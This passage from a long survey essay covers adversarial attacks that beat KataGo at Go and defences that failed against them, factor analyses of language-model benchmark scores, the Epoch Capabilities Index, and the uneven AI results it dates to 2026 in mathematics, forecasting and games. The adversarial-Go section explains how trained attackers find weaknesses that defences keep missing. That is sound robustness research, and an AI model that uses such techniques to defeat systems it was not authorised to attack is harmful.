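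The estimate of 4,500 also depends on the assumption that strength is transitive, because Wang and colleagues derived it by linking results between several programs and a few professionals. That assumption is reasonable for programs playing ordinary Go, but their own adversary violates it.

A rating system would still give the adversary a rating, but it would be high on a server full of KataGo copies and low on a server full of amateurs. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned that anyone can inflate a program's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats.

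### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with encircled groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it then won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different encirclement.

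Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own special training, which had continued for well over a year. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained in turn against each other. The third replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained a new adversary against each defended program.

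| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Special training, up to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75 |
| Special training, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

All these adversaries used encircled groups, but the shape of the ring and the stones inside it varied. These variations hardly matter to a person, who can defend against each in the same way. The defended programs learned to handle the variations they had met but not new ones. Another adversary used a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

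In the nine-round experiment, training defenders to stop known attacks took one-eighteenth of the computing power used to train the attackers. But a defence also has to work against new attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found a successful one every time. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a network that combines the two designs and cuts the success rate of encirclement attacks from 70 to 24 per cent. However, the test used positions from the original attack, not a new adversary trained against the combined network.

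The transformer failed too, so the older network design probably doesn't cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A network with limited capacity gains little in training from learning to judge such rare positions. This explanation fits the evidence well, but nobody has yet confirmed it by training a strong program without self-play and showing that the weakness disappears.

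The problem apparently persists. In August 2026 the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that Ke Jie, the former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, had said people could now beat the best programs by "playing dumb". According to Ke, these players make chaotic moves that draw the program along, and can win even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. He was speaking on a livestream, not reporting an experiment, but his description is close to what Pelrine had done.

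### Cycles and the spinning top

Cycles are common in games and easy to construct in Go. Three players could form one using only legal moves by agreeing that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Each would open in a different corner so that the others could recognize them, and whoever was due to lose would resign.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each strategy uses its early stones to signal which one it is, and the players then produce the result that the cycle requires. The proof shows how complicated Go can be, but it doesn't show how often good players meet cycles, because nobody trying to win would play this way.

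Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of cycles at that level, in which styles of play beat one another in a circle. There are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everybody, but many middling styles that form cycles. For most of their nine games, they sampled about a thousand players, mainly search programs of varying strength. They found the spinning-top shape in the games that people actually play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found it in human chess, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

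If cycles shrink near the top, a single rating should work best for the strongest players. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo seems to contradict this. In the simplest version of the spinning-top model, a game's strategies fall into layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it. The members of a cycle must then share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as a novice.

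Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games do not divide so neatly, and they rank groups of strategies by how well each group does as a whole. A program trained against one particular opponent also differs from the general search programs that made up most of their samples. The spinning top may therefore describe ordinary players accurately but leave out the opponents that matter most to someone looking for a weakness.

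### The average opponent and the worst one

Go programs are stronger than the best human players when those players use ordinary strategies. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. According to the *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), he lost the first game, told reporters that KataGo's second move had ruined his preparation, and won the second game by 4.5 points. He took the match 2–1, according to the *Epoch Times* in Taiwan (2026). Although Shin won, his need for a two-stone head start to make the match close shows that he was the weaker player.

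Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Tseng and colleagues define a stricter standard based on a system's worst performance. A system meets it only if there is no point in a game at which an ordinary skilled player could take over and reliably do much better. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over in time could almost always save the ring.

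The test relies on two real differences between people and programs, though it may seem unfair to KataGo for that reason. Anyone who has a copy of a program can search it for weaknesses. The adversary practised on a frozen copy of KataGo for about a million games, which nobody can do to a person. A fixed program will also make the same kind of mistake again, whereas a human champion who lost a large ring would watch out for rings in the next game.

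How much the weakness matters depends on who the opponents are. Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary opponent but wins only 3 per cent of games against the adversary, while a typical amateur wins half of the games against ordinary opponents and 95 per cent of those against the adversary. KataGo has the better overall record unless more than about 35 per cent of the games are against the adversary. A club player looking for a teacher can therefore ignore the weakness. But if there is a prize for beating KataGo, opponents will learn the adversary's winning plan and use it in a larger share of games.

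Machines have therefore surpassed people at Go on average, but not against every opponent. If each opponent counts as a separate domain, KataGo does not dominate even amateurs, because it loses to an opponent that they beat. This matters for the last step of Good's argument, in which people lose control of the machines. People trying to keep control would look for weaknesses, as Pelrine did, so a machine's average performance would not determine the outcome. But they might not find one in time, since it took a specially trained program to find KataGo's.

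## 2022 to 2026: whether language models' abilities reduce to one factor

Spearman could look for a general factor because the same children took all his tests. Nobody could do this with Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Libratus, because each could play only one game. A single language model, trained on text to predict the next word, will attempt questions about law, school arithmetic, programming and European history. By 2023 there were enough of these models for researchers to study them as Spearman had studied schoolchildren, using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in place of his tests. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, success in one domain is evidence of success in other domains, at least for language models.

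### The first factor studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one and together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, meaning skill at predicting the next word of ordinary text.

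Models with instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to carry out requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). This suggests that developers can improve one ability while damaging another. However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. A second method, better suited to small samples, still gave nearly the same grouping of tasks.

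A single factor dominated in a study of far more models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general factor, as in theories of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

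Part of the difference from people may be that models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores contain less random error. Ilić and Gignac also admit that their tests were more alike than a full set of human tests and included none for spatial ability. They leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise picked up in training.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, linked the general dimension to computing power. They studied 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three for about 97 per cent. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer had trained in much the same way. Within a family,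 the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so each doubling of computing power added about the same amount. The same amount of computing power produced more ability in some families than in others.

### Replications with newer models

The models in these studies are now obsolete. Newer ones include reasoning models such as o1, and many can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. The general factor still appears in these newer models.

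Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard on which one organization had tested every model the same way. Four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance, and the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar factor in 156 models.

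Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23 per cent of the possible scores were available, so they hid some of these and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were best when each model was represented by two numbers, and half were within 4.6 points of the true score. Where no scores were missing, two factors accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance.

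| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component: nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component: 79.4% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a principal component includes some of the variance specific to each test and a factor does not. If 12 tests all correlated at 0.73, the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found, the first component would account for about 75 per cent of the variance. Most of the gap between their result and Zhu's therefore comes from the method. For human tests that correlated at 0.47, the same calculation gives about 51 per cent.

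The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. A strict rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. Zhu's data yield one factor under this rule, but Zhu cites another 2026 study that used a looser rule and found eight factors in 60 models. Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Several factors predicted modestly better than one with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A second factor therefore seems to add some information, though much less than the first.

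A single factor of general ability may not fully capture creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Models that are creative in one domain thus tend to be creative in the others, and better reasoning does not fully explain why.

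### Why the best models look less alike

The general factor is weaker among the leading models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) found that it dominated across all the models on a leaderboard, but that the top half varied along the equivalent of about three to five dimensions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reported a similar change over time. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

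Krakauer's last group had only four models, and he treats the result as provisional. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

Test scores should also correlate less among the best models, for a statistical reason. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated, test-specific part with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 4 across all models, any two tests correlate at 0.8. The leading models differ less in general ability, and if its variance among them is only 1, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though the models work in the same way. A company choosing between two leading models therefore has more reason to look at separate abilities than a historian comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

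### How the Epoch index works

The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. This agreement is the motivation for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

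score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent. With a slope of 2, the scores are 88 and 12 per cent.

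The formula lets researchers compare models that have taken different tests. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0.

1. An old model scores 73 per cent on the easy test, so its ability is about 1.
2. It scores 50 per cent on a medium test, so that test has a difficulty of about 1.
3. A new model scores 73 per cent on the medium test, so its ability is about 2.
4. The new model should therefore score about 88 per cent on the easy test, which it has never taken.

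Real scores never fit exactly, so Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. They fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, because otherwise many sets of numbers would fit equally well. For example, doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged.

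The published index uses different units from Ho and colleagues' original scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that scores are meaningful only for comparing models, and only by the difference between them, not the ratio. The ratio depends on the scale used. GPT-5 scores 15 per cent more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index, but 46 per cent more on the original scale, where the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65.

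### What the index can and cannot predict

Ho and colleagues tested how well Epoch AI's index, which gives each model a single score, predicts models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. On models held back for testing, the index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks with enough data. The index also does not depend much on Epoch AI's choice of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks.

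The index predicts specialized abilities less accurately. Claude models scored higher than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. A highly specialized model may get a low value despite excelling in its own domain, as AlphaFold would. The index also shares the benchmarks' weaknesses, including the possibility that developers have trained models specifically for the tests.

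Forecasters may be tempted to read the pace of progress directly from the index. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, which looks like steady growth. But their formula can also be written as

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

where A is e^C and B is e^D. Every predicted score is the same as before. However, when C rises by 0.55 a year, A grows by 73 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. The benchmark scores cannot tell us which is the true measure of ability. Hutter's example of chess skill showed how a change of units could turn steady progress into an explosion, and the same problem affects an index fitted to real data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no available measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so nobody can use one to establish that AI is "improving exponentially".

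A change in the rate of progress on a fixed scale is more informative. Ho and colleagues found that progress almost doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

### A general factor without a general ability

All these studies measure differences between models, and several causes could make the scores correlate even if models had no general ability.

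Model size is the most obvious reason that scores in different subjects can correlate. Suppose one small model scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in history, and another scores 30 and 20. One large model scores 70 in mathematics and 80 in history, and another scores 80 and 70. Within each size, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at history. Yet across all four models, scores in the two subjects correlate at 0.92 because the large models are better at both. Release dates have a similar effect because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

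Researchers can partly remove such effects by predicting each score from a model's size or release date and then analysing what is left over.

| Study | What the researcher removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

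The general factor shrinks each time but doesn't disappear. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, considers the dominant factor in a set of 19 reasoning tasks to be a proxy for language model size. That seems too strong, because size accounted for only 47 per cent of the variation in the factor. In a new statistical model that included size, the factor split into two large ones, with 41 and 36 per cent of the common variance. A version without size gave almost the same split. The split came from a logistic rescaling of the scores, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. Whether a single factor appears dominant can therefore depend on the units of the scores.

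The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the choice of tests. If nine tests measured one ability and a tenth measured a completely unrelated one, the first component would account for 90 per cent of the variance. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured knowledge and correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they added little variety. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

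Developers also work on many abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

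A second, weaker dimension in Epoch AI's data provides some evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar effort. The evidence is weak because this dimension was barely larger than expected from noise.

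Krakauer also sees specialization beneath the general factor. After he removed the factor from five benchmarks, the ten correlations between them averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the factor would produce a similar value anyway. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and five quantities with equal variances that add up to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25. The pattern of the correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, as one would expect if the two pairs drew on different skills.

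### What a forecaster needs

A forecaster could reply that the cause of these correlations matters little. If larger training runs improve law and programming together, there is good reason to expect next year's models to be better at both, whether the cause is a single underlying ability or the larger training budget. Spearman's critics showed that the same correlations can have several causes, but a forecast can be accurate without identifying the right one.

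Good evidence supports this reply. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their method on 27 newly released models. For each model, they used only data from before its release and five of its own scores. Half of their predictions for the remaining benchmarks were within 4.83 points of the actual score.

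But a forecast for a new domain depends on whether the common cause also affects performance there. In the deep world, better training should improve a model even at tasks that no developer has thought about. In the contingent world, a model improves at a task only if somebody pays to collect suitable training data. This also matters for Chalmers's argument that an ability G, such as programming, could amplify itself and raise another ability H, such as negotiation, along with it. If the two have improved together only because developers worked on both, a machine that improves its own programming won't necessarily become a better negotiator.

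Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether models' scores on it follow the general dimension. This is hard for people outside the AI companies, because they don't know exactly what data the models were trained on.

Even a perfect correlation between models' scores in different domains would not show that models surpass people in every domain. Suppose each model's score in a second domain is a tenth of its score in the first. The correlation is 1, and a single factor explains all the variation in the models' scores, but a model that scores 95 in the first domain scores 9.5 in the second. If people score 50 in both, the model is above them in the first and below them in the second. Factor studies compare models with other models, so they cannot show how models compare with people.

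### Keeping the profile

Other researchers compare models with people one ability at a time. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence that, as Krakauer describes it, requires a system to be at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They based it on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. They gave equal weight to ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory.

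A system that met the standard for all ten abilities would at least match the adult on each, which is close to dominance over that particular list. The profile also shows developers where a system falls short. The total is less useful because it hides these differences. A system with full marks for nine abilities and no ability to store new memories scores 90 per cent, and so does one with 90 per cent for every ability, but the first would struggle with any job that required remembering last week's work. Equal weights are also a choice, like the weights that determined whether system X was smarter than a person. The ten abilities come from studies of people, so they may be the wrong categories for machines.

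In 2025 José Hernández-Orallo, one of Burnell's co-authors, and his colleagues published 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it takes. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Together these abilities form a profile of the model, and researchers can predict whether it will succeed on a new question by comparing the question's demands with that profile.

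The Epoch index estimates a test's difficulty from how well the models in its sample do on it, so the estimate can change when new models are added. The demand scales rate a question without using models' results. They can therefore estimate difficulty in advance, which Moravec's flood metaphor could not do. This works only if the scales include whatever makes the task hard for machines, and rating written questions doesn't measure how hard it is for a machine to cross a crowded room.

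In earlier work, Hernández-Orallo and others had also distinguished generality from level of ability. For example, two systems might each solve 50 of 100 tasks, with ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty. System A solves every task up to level five and none above it, while System B solves half of the tasks at every level. A is more general, because its success depends only on how difficult a task is. B's success might also depend on the subject, for example if it solves all the mathematics and programming tasks and no others.

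Generality in this sense is a property of a single system, so measuring it does not require correlating scores across a population of models. Claim (c) depends on this kind of generality. If A solves a level-five task in one domain, it can solve level-five tasks in the others, but one cannot infer from B's success on the hardest mathematics problem that it can answer an easy question in law. Whether a system counts as general still depends on whether one measures difficulty for people or for machines, and Moravec's paradox shows that these can differ greatly.

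## 2023 to 2026: how unevenly general-purpose systems surpass people

By late 2026 language models were helping to settle mathematical problems that had been open for more than a century, but they could not take over the everyday work of a small research group. People usually call this uneven profile "jagged", a term that goes back to a 2023 experiment. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks about developing a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster, and graders rated their work much more highly. On another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

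Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They had designed the spreadsheet task to be one that GPT-4 would do badly, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. Finding that out requires looking at results in each domain.

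### Mathematics

Anthropic asked its model Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero and has many consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but found a new result on a related problem along the way. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier.

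About three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

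Other famous problems were solved in the same few months. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the next day, called it "an incredible accomplishment". Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November. In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

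These results show that machines can contribute at the highest level of mathematics, but the amount of human help varied widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas OpenAI's models produced most of the 377 results the company released in October with one prompt per result. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but it doesn't show whether Claude would have found the proof alone.

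AI systems' abilities are uneven within mathematics too. Alpöge released no version of the proof for human readers. His attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. Perhaps no writer could make the proof much shorter. But a human mathematician who proves a theorem can normally explain the main idea to colleagues in an hour, so this is another gap between performance and competence in Brooks's sense.

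Models seem better at finding faults than at explaining. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a human author's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis also appeared. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the 940-page proof within hours.

### Forecasting

Mathematics suits machines partly because a computer can check the answer. Forecasting is a useful second case because nobody can check a forecast about an election or a company's sales until the event happens. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, programs that mostly use language models to research a question and estimate a probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

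| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap as large as the latest one would arise by chance about 94 per cent of the time. This does not prove the teams are equal, because the sample is so variable that either side could still have a modest lead. But the professionals no longer win by a statistically significant margin, as they did in three of the first four seasons.

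The gap nearly doubled between the first season and the fourth, and anyone who extended that trend in mid-2025 would have expected the bots to fall further behind. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote that year that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August 2026 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). A bot was then leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and programs, and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP reported after the contest that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI system had won. On a separate test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that models had likely matched superforecasters, who are people with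 a record of unusually accurate predictions.

Whether bots are as good as people still depends on which people they are compared with. When Wilson ranked everybody individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten. The contrast is sharper in *AI forecasting in 2026*, which follows the bots that Metaculus runs itself. One of them came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3 per cent of 1,130 entrants, but 33rd place is below the middle among the 54 people who had forecast on most of the questions.

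### Chess, poker and bargaining

Unlike AlphaZero's networks or Pluribus, a language model can play any game described to it in words. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine learning competitions, has run matches between models in its Game Arena since August 2025. The arena began with chess, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) recounts, and later added other games.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as of February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. A model received the position and earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves, and it lost the game if it attempted four illegal moves in a row. In two-player no-limit hold'em, each pair played 20,000 hands, playing every deal twice with the cards swapped, as in the Libratus match. The table gives results for nine of the models, with poker winnings converted to thousandths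 of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,325 | −152 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,297 | 55 |
| o3 | 1,009 | 297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 466 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 271 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −192 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −949 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 128 |

According to these ratings, Gemini 3 Pro should take more than 99 per cent of the points in a chess match against Claude Opus 4.5. Claude made money at poker, though, while Gemini lost money. GPT-5 mini, which played chess much better than either Claude model here, lost more at poker than it would have by folding every hand.

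The chess and poker rankings of these nine models have a correlation of only 0.12, whereas Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between rankings on different benchmarks. Nine models is a small sample, and all were among the best available at the time, which lowers correlations for the statistical reason given earlier. Even so, the chess results would have been almost no help in choosing a model to play poker.

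Playing style partly explains the poker results. Gemini 3 Pro chose to put money into the pot in 55 per cent of its hands, while GPT-5.2 did so in 96 per cent. Such caution loses money in a two-player game, because one of the two must post the big blind every hand. Memorized openings do not seem to explain the chess results. The models all favoured the Sicilian Defence when they chose their own openings, but the ranking stayed much the same when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started each game from one of 20 popular openings.

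The two Gemini models led in chess and Werewolf but not in poker. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote to find the two werewolves hidden among them. Going by human categories, one might expect the same models to excel at Werewolf and poker, since both involve bluffing.

By November the Arena had grown to 39 models and ten games. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined 147,015 contests in games including checkers, Four in a Row, poker, bargaining and word association. They gave every game the same total weight and fitted one Elo-like rating to each model. They acknowledge that this assumes a single strength can summarize a model's play across all the games.

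They also built a profile for each model. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each game demands of six abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and inferring what other players are thinking, and results in a game counted towards the abilities it demands. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating but opposite strengths. When they played each other, Opus won 54 to 13, with one draw, at board games other than chess. Sol won at poker, by 118 sessions to 82, and at bargaining, with 8 wins, 12 draws and 2 losses.

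However, each model also did roughly two to three times as much reasoning per turn in the games it won. The profiles may therefore reflect how much a model reasons in a game as well as how well it could play. Similarly, two settings had once led to an underestimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on ARC-AGI-3.

The highest-ranked model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored at or near the top on all six abilities, as one would expect if the abilities of general models were rising together. However, eleven of the 39 models had no poker results, so not every profile is based on the same ten games.

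Further down, the overall rating ranks models differently from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the other leading attempt at a single number. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch index. In the Game Arena, GPT-6 Astra came fourth and Opus 5.5 eleventh, slightly behind its own predecessor, Opus 5. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Epoch index, but their game ratings predict that Argon would take 68 per cent of the points between them. The rankings differ because the two scores average over different tasks.

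Neither Game Arena study included human players, so the ratings don't show whether these models surpass people. Specialized programs remain a much cheaper way to play well. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports that small agents trained by self-play beat two freely available language models at a card game with hidden cards. Each of the 20 best agents played 200 games against each model. In the Game Arena, 100 hands of poker cost about $35 in computing, so four such sessions cost about as much as computing the whole blueprint strategy of Pluribus. The advantage of the language models is that nobody had to build a new one for each game.

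### Software, office work and physical work

General models can also play a game by writing a program that plays it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a bot for the strategy video game *StarCraft: Brood War*, then pits the bot against bots written by people. GPT-6 Astra did best of the models in October, but its bot won 7 per cent of its games against the three strongest human-written bots.

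The figure should be read with caution because the human authors did not have the models' one-hour limit. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents during the hour, which suggests that working habits matter here as well as programming skill. Still, the test conflicts with the common view that machines have more or less mastered software. It required models to find out by trial what their code should do, which is a different skill from writing correct code.

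Tests of office work had a similar result. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate the organization. Mantell and Stewart reported that the answer was "not yet". The same newsletter reported, however, that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

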